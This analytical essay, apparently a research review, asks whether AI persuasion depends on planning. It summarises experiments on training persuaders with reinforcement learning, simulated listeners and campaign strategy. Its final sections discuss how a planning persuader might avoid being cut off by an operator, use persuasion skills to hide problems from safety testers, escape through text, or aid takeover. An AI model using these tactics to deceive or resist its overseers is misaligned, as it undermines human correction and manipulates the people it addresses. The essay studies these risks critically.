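Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their candidate replies were too similar for the reward model's choice to make much difference. All the candidates in a conversation also followed the same persuasion instruction. If a model was told to lead with evidence, all 12 candidates would do so, and the reward model would rarely be choosing between an argument and a question. The 0.63 points are therefore a poor guide to what thorough training on whole conversations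 could achieve.

It is also unclear whether looking ahead produced the gains. Where the reward model made a persuader more effective, it also increased the number of factual claims, and on the Llama models the share of accurate claims fell by about 2 percentage points. A reward model that only preferred replies with more factual claims might have achieved much of the same result. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the reward model gave any group of models. The newer version's claims were also much less accurate, and OpenAI hasn't explained what it changed in training.

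Researchers could use the reward model to test, with little extra work, whether looking ahead helps. To prevent overfitting, the team also trained it to predict whether the participant would give the latest message a thumbs up, meaning that they found it particularly compelling. Using the same reward model and the same candidate replies, one persuader could pick replies by predicted thumbs up, which would make it roughly reactive, while another looked ahead by picking them by predicted final effect. If the second changed people's minds more, that would be fairly direct evidence that aiming at the end of the conversation helps.

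### Practising on single messages

Cheng and You compared one round of persuasion with three, using language models as both persuaders and listeners. The listener reported its view of a claim on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, the best persuader, moved a Llama 3.1 8B listener by 0.23 of a point in one round and by 1.27 points in three. GPT-4o moved the same listener by 0.06 of a point in one round and by 0.62 in three. They conclude that persuasive power grows disproportionately when a model can adapt its strategy.

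Three rounds also give the persuader three messages instead of one, however, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on the listener. These are DeepSeek-R1's results with three of them:

| Model playing the listener | One round | Three rounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 1.27 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.48 | 1.81 | 1.2 |

In the largest trial with people, conversations had about 1.5 times the effect of a single message. The ratio happens to be the same on Qwen. But conversation seemed to account for nearly all of the effect on Llama and to matter little on Mistral, so testing on only one model could be misleading.

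The larger models' messages became less alike from round to round. Cheng and You also take this as a sign of strategy, since releasing information gradually would have that effect, but so would simply avoiding repetition.

They then trained a small persuader, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on about 2,700 cases. In each case:

1. The persuader reads the claim, the listener's starting view and the positions the listener can take.
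2. It writes a message.
3. The listener, played by Llama 3.1 8B, reads the message and picks a position on the scale.
4. The reward is the score for that position minus the score for the starting view.
5. An algorithm adjusts the persuader so that well-rewarded messages become more likely.

They tried two algorithms for the last step. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces messages that do better than the prediction. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) has no second network. The persuader writes several messages for the same case, and the algorithm compares each reward Rᵢ with the others in the group:

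Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If four messages earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 3, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.22. The last message gets a score of 1.63 and becomes more likely, while the first two get −0.82 each and become less likely.

Training with either algorithm raised the persuader's average gain over three rounds with Llama from 0.21 to 0.38 of a scale point, an increase equivalent to about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With a single message, the gain barely changed (from −0.01 to 0.03). The trained persuader also did better with two listeners it had never practised on. With Mistral, PPO raised its three-round gain from 1.34 to 1.67 points.

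In Cheng and You's training procedure, each practice case ends after one message. The persuader therefore had no chance to learn that one reply can prepare for another, but it still improved in three-round conversations. This suggests that a system can get better at whole conversations just by getting better at single messages. The result supports the reactive account only modestly, though, because the untrained DeepSeek-R1 still did more than three times as well with the same listener.

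### Practising on whole conversations

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader on conversations of up to six turns and tried to work out which turns had helped. Their method, PROBE-RPO, uses a simulated listener with a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief, a perceived threat to their identity, a dislike of pressure or mixed feelings. The scenarios include advice on money, health care and problems at work.

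The listener is instructed to become permanently resistant to any strategy the persuader uses more than twice without progress. It is also instructed to grow more resistant when the persuader uses pushy language, and to lose trust more easily than it gains it. Planning should help most under these conditions, because a wrong guess does lasting harm.

After each reply from the listener, the method measures what the listener thinks:

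1. The software makes a copy of the conversation and adds three yes-or-no questions to it. They ask whether the persuader has understood the listener's real worry, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal.
2. For each question, it reads the probabilities that the listener model gives to "yes" and "no", and subtracts the second from the first. The result is between −1 and 1.
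3. It averages the three results to get the listener's belief Bₜ and throws away the copy, so the questions never enter the real conversation.
4. The turn earns a reward of (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the belief starts at −0.8. It rises to −0.6 after the persuader's opening question, to 0.2 after a detailed plan, and to 0.6 after a request for a decision. Each turn's reward is half the change in belief, so the rewards are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. They add up to half the total change, so the persuader can't get a larger total reward by dragging out the conversation.

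The algorithm credits each turn with its own reward plus all the later ones, and compares the total with what is typical for that scenario. If it credited each turn only with its own reward, it would train a reactive persuader, which tries to maximise Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁. The opening question above has a total of 0.7, of which only 0.1 is its own reward. If conversations that begin with this question tend to go better than others, training makes the question more likely, even though it hardly moved the listener at the time.

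The final decision earns a separate reward of 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. Another language model judges the persuader's overall strategy and adjusts this reward by up to 2 points. The persuader holds four conversations in each practice scenario, and GRPO compares them. If all four earn the same final reward, comparing those rewards gives the algorithm nothing to learn from, so the belief rewards are especially useful in that case.

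Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, in several ways and tested each version on 120 new scenarios:

| Persuader | Listener fully accepted |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without extra training | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for the final decision | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for the decision and overall strategy | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded only for changes in belief | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, with all three rewards (PROBE-RPO) | 52.5% |

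The full method beat the best of the other versions by 16.7 percentage points. The table mainly shows that training works better when the algorithm has evidence about which turns helped. It doesn't compare planning with reacting, because all the trained versions learned from the results of whole conversations. The natural reactive comparison would be a version that uses the same belief rewards but credits each one only to its own turn, which the table doesn't include.

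The advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Doubling the weight on the belief rewards cut full acceptance to 30%, below that of the version without belief rewards. Liu and colleagues trained the model once at each weight and compared the best saved version from each run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

About 80% of the trained persuader's opening messages contained a question about the listener's concerns. In later turns it asked fewer questions, gave more practical detail, and requested a decision more often. Nobody had instructed it to divide the conversation this way. It picked up the habit of asking about the listener first from practice, while o1-preview, a much larger model, rarely did this in MindGames.

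But Liu and colleagues designed a setting that rewards asking questions. The listener hides its reason for resisting, and one of the three belief questions is whether the persuader has understood its worry. A thoughtful question can therefore earn reward in the same turn, so a purely reactive persuader might have learned to ask as well. Asking first was also not enough on its own, since Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a similar pattern without extra training and won full acceptance half as often.

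Most of PROBE-RPO's advantage came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision. Only 17.5% of its conversations ended that way, compared with 39.2% for the best of the other trained versions. Listeners rejected its proposal in 9.2% of conversations, more than with several other persuaders. The model may have learned, in part, when to ask for a commitment, which is useful in sales but different from finding better reasons.

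Other trained persuaders plan over types of argument instead of exact wording. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained a system to ask for donations to the charity Save the Children. In each turn, it chooses one of 27 strategies, such as an appeal to logic or to the charity's credibility, and finds a suitable sentence in a collection of human conversations. A network estimates the value Q of each strategy, given the conversation so far and a running guess at the listener's personality. Training moves each estimate towards

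rₜ + γ × (the value of the best strategy in the next turn),

where rₜ is the reward for the present turn and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. If γ were 0, this would be a reactive persuader. Zeng and colleagues report that the guesses about personality increased the total reward, and that a penalty for changes of mind led to fewer withdrawn promises. The donors in these tests were simulated, and the rewards were estimates from other models, so no money was at stake.

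### Planning just before each reply

A system can also plan without special training, by doing extra computation before it answers. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) introduced an early example, GDP-Zero, which uses a search method from programs that play board games. Before each reply, a language model simulates both sides of several possible continuations and estimates how close each comes to a donation. The system then picks the most promising move. In the paper's evaluation, GDP-Zero's replies won up to 59% of comparisons with ChatGPT's. This is a small lead, since 50% would mean no preference, and the reply an evaluator prefers may not be the one that changes a listener's mind.

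*A Thousand Faces*, by Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026), compares ways of preparing a reply, using 1,000 simulated listeners whose opinions come from particular experiences. For example, two people may both find camping exhausting, one because their tent leaked and the other because they did all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent would answer only the first person's objection. A persuader succeeds only if the listener explicitly accepts with no remaining conditions.

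Zhuang and colleagues tested three methods. *Direct* just writes the next message. *Meta* first infers the listener's beliefs and desires and makes a plan based on them. *Strategic*, which they adapted from the work of Cheng and You, estimates where the listener now stands and updates its arguments to fit. DeepSeek did all the planning and writing, while three different models took turns as listener and judge:

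| Model playing the listener and the judge | Direct | Meta | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 19.5% | 21.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25.2% | 34.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 10.0% |

Strategic beat Direct by 5 to 24 percentage points and roughly doubled the success rate with every listener. This gain may not come from planning ahead, because a careful reactive persuader would also estimate the listener's current position and choose arguments to fit it, without thinking about later turns. Strategic also lets DeepSeek think before it writes. A fairer comparison would give Direct the same amount of thinking, limited to how best to answer the latest message.

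Meta is closer to planning theory of mind, and it helped much less. On CToMPersu, one of the older tests in the comparison, it changed the success rate by less than one percentage point with each of the three models. Meta infers beliefs and desires, so it should have done especially well on this test, which gives its listeners explicit ones. Either DeepSeek infers beliefs and desires badly, or it already uses them without a separate planning step.

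The best-known system that combined planning with conversation is Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Cicero predicted the other players' moves, chose its own, and used a language model to write messages that fitted its plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average.

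Cicero's success doesn't establish that planning makes AI persuasive to real people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, later ran about two dozen games between people and Cicero and concluded that it won mainly through its moves on the board. Although it could plan several moves ahead, it had difficulty with both persuasion and deception.

### What can simulated listeners show?

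Most of the apparent evidence for planning comes from tests in which language models play the listeners, and how hard they are to persuade depends a great deal on how researchers set them up. With DeepSeek as both persuader and listener, the Direct method succeeded with 78% to 99% of listeners in three older tests but with 20% in *A Thousand Faces*, which changed the listeners' backgrounds and the standard for success. The same model also plays the listener and judges the result, so it is hard to tell whether Qwen's success rates are low because the listener is hard to persuade or because the judging is strict.

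Simulated listeners also make things up about themselves. Zhuang and colleagues checked how many of a listener's statements about its own past and views were supported by the description it was given. The figure was 35% in an older test called DailyPersuasion, 62% in CToMPersu and 85% for their own listeners. Working out what a listener cares about gains a persuader little if the listener invents a new concern in its next message. Poorly simulated listeners may therefore hide a real benefit of planning, and could explain why Meta did so little in the older tests.

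Researchers have mostly checked whether simulated listeners look believable. Cheng and You asked 45 people to read 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and a simulated listener, and they generally found the direction and size of the listener's opinion change reasonable. But a reader who finds a change of mind plausible might not have changed her own mind in the same conversation.

Sometimes the conversations are not even very believable. In a sample conversation that Zeng and colleagues publish, the persuader asks how much the listener would like to give. The listener replies by asking whether $2 would "feel comfortable for you today" and explains how many children it could feed. The system counts this reply as a promise to donate, even though the listener has started doing the persuader's job.

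A trained persuader may also learn to raise the measure of belief without persuading the listener. When Liu and colleagues gave the belief rewards too much weight, the persuader raised the simulated listener's measured belief to about 0.67, as high as their best version did, but won full acceptance of the proposal less often (30% compared with 52.5%).

On the other hand, the persuader doesn't seem to have learned only the quirks of Qwen3-14B, the model it practised on. Across 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance 52% of the time when Qwen3-14B played the listener, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With all three listeners, it beat every untrained persuader in the comparison. This is encouraging, but language models learn from similar text and may share weaknesses that people lack, such as giving in to any sufficiently detailed plan.

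MindGames shows that errors can also go in the other direction, because a researcher who had tested o3 only on the bot would have badly underestimated how well it persuades people. A simulated listener may be too easy or too hard to persuade, and we can't tell which without testing people.

A better check could test a simulated listener with persuaders whose effects on people are already known, such as the eight persuasion instructions from the largest trial. If their effects on the simulated listener fell in roughly the same order as their effects on people, we would have some reason to trust its results for a new method. But if deep canvassing worked best on it, a persuader that had learned to ask questions first might be succeeding more because of how the listener was simulated than because the method is persuasive.

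### Has anyone tested such training on people?

At least one team has trained a better persuader by applying reinforcement learning to whole conversations. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2025) started with finished conversations, where they knew how the listener had responded. A language model reviewed each one and suggested what the speaker should have said instead, and the team trained a new agent on the improved conversations. They report that it greatly outperformed existing dialogue agents in a study with real people. The agent provided emotional support and asked for charitable donations. In both tasks the listener may want to be understood more than to hear evidence, so a legislator deciding how to vote on a safety bill may respond differently.

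On political opinions, the best evidence from people is still the reward model's gains of 2.32 and 0.63 points. Its training targeted the end of the conversation, so the gains may reflect a small but real benefit from looking ahead. But the reward model also selected replies with more facts, which could explain the gains equally well without any such benefit.

PROBE-RPO's larger improvement would be much stronger evidence for planning if it carried over to people, but Liu and colleagues say that is an open question. There is some reason to expect a smaller effect in people, because deep canvassing also starts with questions and did relatively badly with them. But a persuader that had learned when to spend a turn on a question, from thousands of conversations, might do better than a model following a fixed instruction.

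## Would persuading publics and governments take more than one good conversation?

Even an AI persuader that has learned when to ask and when to argue could fail to change a government's policy. Nearly all the experiments so far measured paid participants' opinions a few minutes after one chat. A legislator may have weeks before a vote to hear from many other people and change her mind back. So planning could matter across several conversations even if it adds little within one.

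### How quickly do the effects fade?

In the largest trial, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 listeners again after five to ten months and found that much less of the effect remained.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that American states charge their own residents. The chatbot and the video had almost the same effect, and the two effects faded at the same rate:

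| Study | Persuader | Effect straight after | Effect later | Time between | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest trial | GPT-4o | – | – | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.36 of a point (five-point scale) | 0.21 | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues | Video of a teacher | 0.35 of a point | 0.20 | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Expert persuaders | AI | 12.9 points (0–100) | 1.9 | 5–10 months | 14% |
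| Expert persuaders | People | 7.3 points | 0.4 | 5–10 months | 5% |

Part of the effect seems to fade fast while a small part lasts. If the whole effect shrank by 60% every month, only 1% would be left after five months, and the AI's effect in the study of experts would have been undetectable. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues. The 1.9-point estimate is also uncertain (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' 0.4 points could easily be zero.

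The fading might hide a benefit of planning. Researchers found that giving information was more persuasive than deep canvassing, but they compared the strategies immediately after the conversation. If people hold on to reasons they worked out for themselves, a persuader that starts with questions could be less persuasive at first but more persuasive six months later. Hackenburg and colleagues cite David Broockman and Joshua Kalla's canvassing experiments, published in 2016 and 2020, as evidence that long personal conversations can durably change political attitudes.

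The expert study offers little support for this idea. Most of its human persuaders said they relied on stories, values or questions more than on facts, yet the share of their effect that lasted was no larger than the fact-heavy AI's. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule the idea out, since the lasting share could have been anything up to about a quarter for both the AI and the people. The canvassers in Broockman and Kalla's experiments also talked with people in person, which may leave a stronger impression than text.

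It may hardly matter that persuasion fades when someone makes a decision only once. For example, a persuader can talk to a legislator the day before she votes. Keeping the law in force is harder because her successors can repeal it, and a halt to AI development would need support for years.

### Repeating a conversation and planning a campaign

One way to counter fading persuasive effects is to talk to people again. This takes a list of names and a *scheduler*, a program that starts a new conversation every month. The persuader in each conversation can be purely reactive, even if it reads the transcripts of earlier conversations.

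In a *planned campaign*, the persuader chooses what to do in one contact based on what it will make possible in a later one, perhaps with somebody else. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the legislator has a 10% chance of voting for the bill and there is time for two conversations before the vote. Her party's whip, who tells members how to vote, opposes the bill. As long as he opposes it, a first conversation with her raises her chance of voting for it by 10 percentage points, and a second raises it by 5. If he drops his opposition, one conversation with her raises it by 50 points. A conversation with him gets him to drop his opposition half the time, but her chance doesn't change unless the persuader also talks to her.

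A system that always picks the contact with the largest immediate gain talks to her twice and raises the chance to 25%. A planner talks to the whip first and then to her, which raises it to an average of 10 + ½ × 50 + ½ × 10 = 40%. All of the value of talking to the whip comes later, as with the question in the earlier example with two kinds of legislator.

However, a person could do the planning. Any experienced lobbyist knows to start with the whip, and could decide the order of the meetings and leave the talking to a reactive AI system. So a campaign may need planning without needing an AI that plans, as long as people are good enough at planning it.

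It is unclear how much more persuasive simple repetition would be. If one conversation shifted opinion by a lasting 2 points, ten could shift it by 20, but only if the later ones added something new. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them, though they tested only one conversation per person. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

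*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of conversations repeated on a schedule. Each of 770 Italian adults talked with the same model about the same subject, such as climate change, once a week for four weeks. Hidden instructions told the model to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, keep its later replies to about 100 words, and never let the participant change the subject. None of these instructions involved preparing for the following week.

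All participants talked with a model and reported after each session how much it had changed their opinion, so the data can't show how much four conversations persuade people compared with one or none. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, which suggests that many people drop out when asked to have repeated conversations.

### From opinions to actions

A government is more likely to respond to what people do than to what they tell a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured donations in the last experiment of the expert study. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years.

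Compared with the control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI group was 6 percentage points more likely than the canvasser group to give anything, and its donors gave about 13 pence more.

The researchers had told the AI to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but listeners noticed other tactics too. They rated the AI furthest above the canvassers for helping them plan when and how to act (15.0 points) and for leading them through growing commitments (12.6 points). Its lead for information about the effect of a donation was smaller (10.3 points).

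A persuader that plans ahead might seek a series of growing commitments, because each small "yes" prepares the listener for a larger one. But the AI also scored higher than the canvassers on every other item, so people who felt convinced may have given it high marks for everything. The ratings reflect listeners' impressions and don't show that the AI planned the sequence.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people a new £1 bonus. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it people donated. This may not matter much to a charity, which already has the first donation, but a movement that needs people to keep writing to their representatives would have to persuade them again.

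For the donation experiment, the researchers chose a strategy that had worked in their earlier study of petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults on causes such as nuclear disarmament and electoral reform. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their real name and email address on a petition page. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

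The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. These correlations are weak evidence that opinions and actions are unrelated, because they rest on so few points. For the eight strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

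The results for particular strategies are more informative. Giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective at getting signatures:

| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the other strategies during the conversation | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead the person through growing commitments | 20.6 |
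| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

This is probably the best reason to doubt that the results on claim density apply to political action. It also mildly supports the view that planning helps, since the ladder of commitments beat presenting facts by 4.4 points. But an AI can follow the ladder from a fixed instruction, and helping people plan their own next step did just as well. The AI that could adapt its strategy beat the best single strategy by only 2.5 points. All eight strategies produced large increases, so getting someone to have the conversation may matter more than what the AI does in it.

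The effect on opinions was mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the effect on signing was mainly among those who did. A campaign for safety tests might therefore achieve more by getting existing supporters to write to the legislator than by trying to change the minds of people who disagree. The campaign would need to find supporters and have a short conversation with each, but it wouldn't need an AI that can win over committed opponents.

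### Will people have the conversation?

Signing a petition takes little effort, giving away part of a £1 bonus costs little, and the researchers paid people to take part. To estimate what a real campaign would pay to recruit people, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements from Meta, Facebook's parent company. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. Including about 5 cents to run the chatbot, each conversation cost $3.68.

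In their survey experiment, about 5 in every 100 people still supported the tuition policy a month later because of the conversation. If conversations from the advertisements worked equally well, the cost per persuaded voter would be

$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74.

Offering people $1 to talk to the chatbot reduced the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $48. Chen and colleagues put the cost for ordinary video advertisements at $100, so the chatbot looks cheaper.

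However, that comparison depends on a very pessimistic assumption about the advertisements. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and applied no discount to the chatbot. With the median answer, an advertisement that costs 5 cents to show would persuade 0.7% of viewers instead of 0.05%, and the cost would fall to about $7 per voter persuaded, much less than the chatbot's.

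The chatbot also wasn't clearly more persuasive once it had people's attention. In a second experiment on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds did about as well as conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chatbot's instructions drew on training materials for canvassers and emphasised listening and rapport, so a version that gave more facts might have done better than the advertisements. Still, this is more evidence that a single message can persuade about as well as a conversation, and it is easier to deliver to millions of people.

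Chen and colleagues also found that the number of people they could draw into a conversation was a tighter limit than money. In the campaign that paid people $1, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. That could decide a close election but would not amount to a change in national opinion.

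These figures date from early 2025 and assume that the persuader has to recruit strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people now talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that made its own chatbot argue for a position would already have an audience, and people would come back without anyone scheduling it. The chatbot would still only need to respond well when the subject came up.

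### Rivals who answer back

In these experiments, no second persuader argued the other side to the same listener. In politics, an industry group that learns of an AI campaign for safety tests can run its own campaign against them. If both sides have similar systems and can reach the same audience, much of the effect may cancel out. The AI's persuasive advantage over human experts would then help only the side with better access, or the companies that decide what their models will argue for.

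Competition could make planning more valuable. A persuader that expects the industry group to raise relocation costs can answer that argument before the legislator hears it, or hold back a reply so the group has no time to prepare for it. But a persuader can use the same foresight in a single memo. And if it is sure of another meeting, it can wait and respond to what the group said. Planning helps most when the persuader has few chances to speak and its opponent speaks last.

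Rivals may also have the advantage of already being trusted. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's lead over unfamiliar persuaders may not extend to people the listener knows and trusts. Some of the colleagues who will tell the legislator to vote no have worked with her for years.

### Officials who answer to others

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these trials tested persuasion on legislators, ministers or civil servants. It would be risky to infer how they would respond from the responses of paid volunteers. In the expert study, 48% of the people who opposed a policy before talking with the AI supported it straight afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% of initial opponents who talked with the various groups of human persuaders. Nobody knows whether legislators would change sides as easily on a subject they have argued about in public.

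She could also be fully persuaded and still vote against the bill, because her party or her voters would punish her for supporting it. Another conversation with her wouldn't change that, so the persuader would have to work on the people she answers to. The order in which the persuader approached them might matter, as in the example with the whip. The case for planning is probably strongest here, though it rests on reasoning about how governments work rather than on experimental results.

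Planning within the conversation may be less useful with officials than with the public, because an experienced legislator may not answer questions frankly. Her staff also decide whom she meets and can check a doubtful statistic before she repeats it. They may not give a meeting to an AI that relies on making many claims, and they would probably reject some of those claims after checking them.

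## If persuasion does take planning, is it the dangerous kind?

The last step of the three-step argument says that the planning behind strong persuasion is the kind that makes an AI agent dangerous. An AI campaign that talks to the party whip before it talks to the legislator is planning, but a chess program also plans, and nobody expects it to fight its operators. To test this step, we have to separate several properties that the word "planning" covers.

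### Four properties of a planner

- *Lookahead* is how far into the future the system weighs the results of what it does now.
- *Range* is how many kinds of action it can choose from.
- *Persistence* is whether its goal outlasts the conversation or task.
- *Transfer* is whether its skill carries over to other tasks.

| | Chess engine | Planning persuader confined to one chat | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
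| Lookahead | Many moves | A few turns | Days to months |
| Range | Legal moves | Any text, to one listener | Text, code, purchases, messages to anyone |
| Persistence | Ends with the game | Ends with the chat | Lasts until the agent succeeds or somebody stops it |
| Transfer | Almost none | Probably some, to other ways of influencing people | Wide |

Lookahead alone can't make an AI dangerous, since a chess engine looks much further ahead than a persuader in a six-turn chat. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) sets a threshold for when the future mostly depends on solving alignment. To meet it, an AI must be able to make general plans across different areas of activity over months, well enough to do 90% of a chief executive's job, and must be either superintelligent in some strategically important area or widely deployed. A persuader confined to one chat looks ahead far less than this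 threshold requires.

Its range is harder to judge, because the listener can do things that the persuader can't. What an AI writes to a legislator can lead to a new law, and what it writes to an engineer who maintains its servers can lead to a change in those servers. This is why *AGI Ruin* treats text that people only read as a possible means of escape for a very capable system.

A goal that ends with the chat still gives the system some reason to avoid interruption. In the earlier example with two kinds of legislator, a planner that has just asked its question has gained nothing yet, while a reactive persuader has gained 3 points on average. If an operator closes the chat at that moment, the planner loses all 10 points it expected, so it would do better to avoid anything that might make the operator close the chat. But it has no goal left once the chat is over, so it would have no reason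 to copy itself to another server or mislead next month's safety inspectors.

### What a persuader shares with a deceiver

The best case for the third step is that persuasion and deception draw on the same abilities. A persuader has to predict how someone will react, decide what to leave out, and choose words for their effects. To beat the MindGames bot, an AI system has to withhold facts that would spoil the result. If a safety tester asks the system whether it has ever tried to get round its restrictions, the same ability to choose which true facts to mention would help it hide a problem.

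However, these abilities don't give a system a reason to resist correction. A good negotiator may be able to mislead her own employer, but she would also need a motive. An AI that misleads its developers to avoid correction would need a goal that correction would interfere with and that lasts beyond the current conversation. A persuasive AI therefore probably has some of what a dangerous agent needs, but not necessarily all of it.

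Planning is also distinct from manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's ability to reason, and deception as the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons that the listener can examine. None of these definitions involves planning ahead. A persuader that asks the legislator what worries her and then answers honestly is planning, but it isn't manipulating her. A chatbot may be manipulating a customer when it tells her that her flight is booked and it isn't, even if it planned nothing.

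The word "deliberately" is awkward when applied to a language model. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a definition that avoids this problem by counting any output that is false or causes false beliefs as deception, whatever the system intends. That definition may be enough if the aim is to protect the legislator from false beliefs. It is less useful for predicting whether a system will resist its developers, because that depends on what the system is trying to achieve.

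Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested whether manipulation makes a model more persuasive. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, Gemini 3 Pro spent at least five turns arguing for a choice about public policy, money or health. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics. They gave another a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

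This is mild evidence that a persuader can succeed without becoming a skilled manipulator. It is only mild because Akbulut and colleagues counted any change in belief or behaviour as success, including changes that came from honest arguments.

### Could short plans be enough?

Barnes argues that persuasion may become powerful well before AI systems can plan over long periods. Even if a developer rewards a model based on what listeners believe several days after a chat, the model only has to learn how to handle the chat, which is much easier than learning to act in the world for days or years. It can start by imitating people who persuade well, and the listener's tone gives it an early sign of how the conversation is going.

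Feedback would also be affordable. If a developer spent $100 million on paying people $20 an hour for ten-minute chats, it would get

100,000,000 / 20 × 6 = 30 million conversations,

which is over 300 times as many as in the largest trial with people.

Barnes gives rough probabilities that three kinds of persuader will become feasible at least a year before AI systems can do long-range strategic planning:

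- *Highly competent persuasion* (15%): people talk to a charismatic AI for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie to them. About half of them then trust it above all other sources for at least the next few days.
- *A companion* (30%): after some months, about half of users have an emotional bond with the AI, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would.
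- *An assistant* (30%): about half of users turn to the AI for advice on questions they can't check, and let it filter the information they receive.

She calls these numbers "very made-up". The 15% partly reflects her doubt that anybody can build such a persuader in time, so it doesn't mean that she gives an 85% chance to persuasion needing long plans. Evolution presumably selected against people who were easy to manipulate, so she doesn't expect many easy tricks to remain.

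Barnes guessed that persuading most people would depend largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and faked empathy, and less on careful argument. That guess looks weaker now, because giving people information worked better than most such tactics in the political trials. But this doesn't weaken her point about planning much, since a model can recite facts without planning ahead.

She also describes how a persuader can get around the fact that persuasion fades. It only has to become a source that someone trusts and returns to before the effect wears off. The goal then outlasts each conversation, but it may belong to the company that designed the product, and the model may have no information about it.

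### Who does the optimising?

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, goes further in separating persuasion from agency. He asks in his subtitle whether there could be an "AI takeover without AGI or agency". His persuasion tools include chatbots, software that analyses which messages work, news feeds that select what people see, and coaches that tell a human what to say next. He argues that such tools can keep improving without anything close to an AGI.

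In one of his examples, a tool has learned from millions of conversations that a certain sequence works. It brings up the idea that we live in a simulation, challenges the listener about prejudice against machine consciousness, says something sympathetic and changes the subject. The next week, half of these listeners go along with an argument for machine rights, compared with the usual 10%.

The tool could have found that week-long sequence just by counting which steps tended to come after which, even though it looks like a plan. A chatbot could then follow the script without looking ahead.

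Message testing is even simpler. Suppose a campaign has a model write N memos, shows each to n readers, and keeps the one with the best result. Let σ be how much the memos' true effects vary (as a standard deviation), and s how much individual readers' changes of opinion vary. If both are roughly bell-shaped, the expected gain from using the winner instead of a typical memo is

k × σ² / √(σ² + s²/n),

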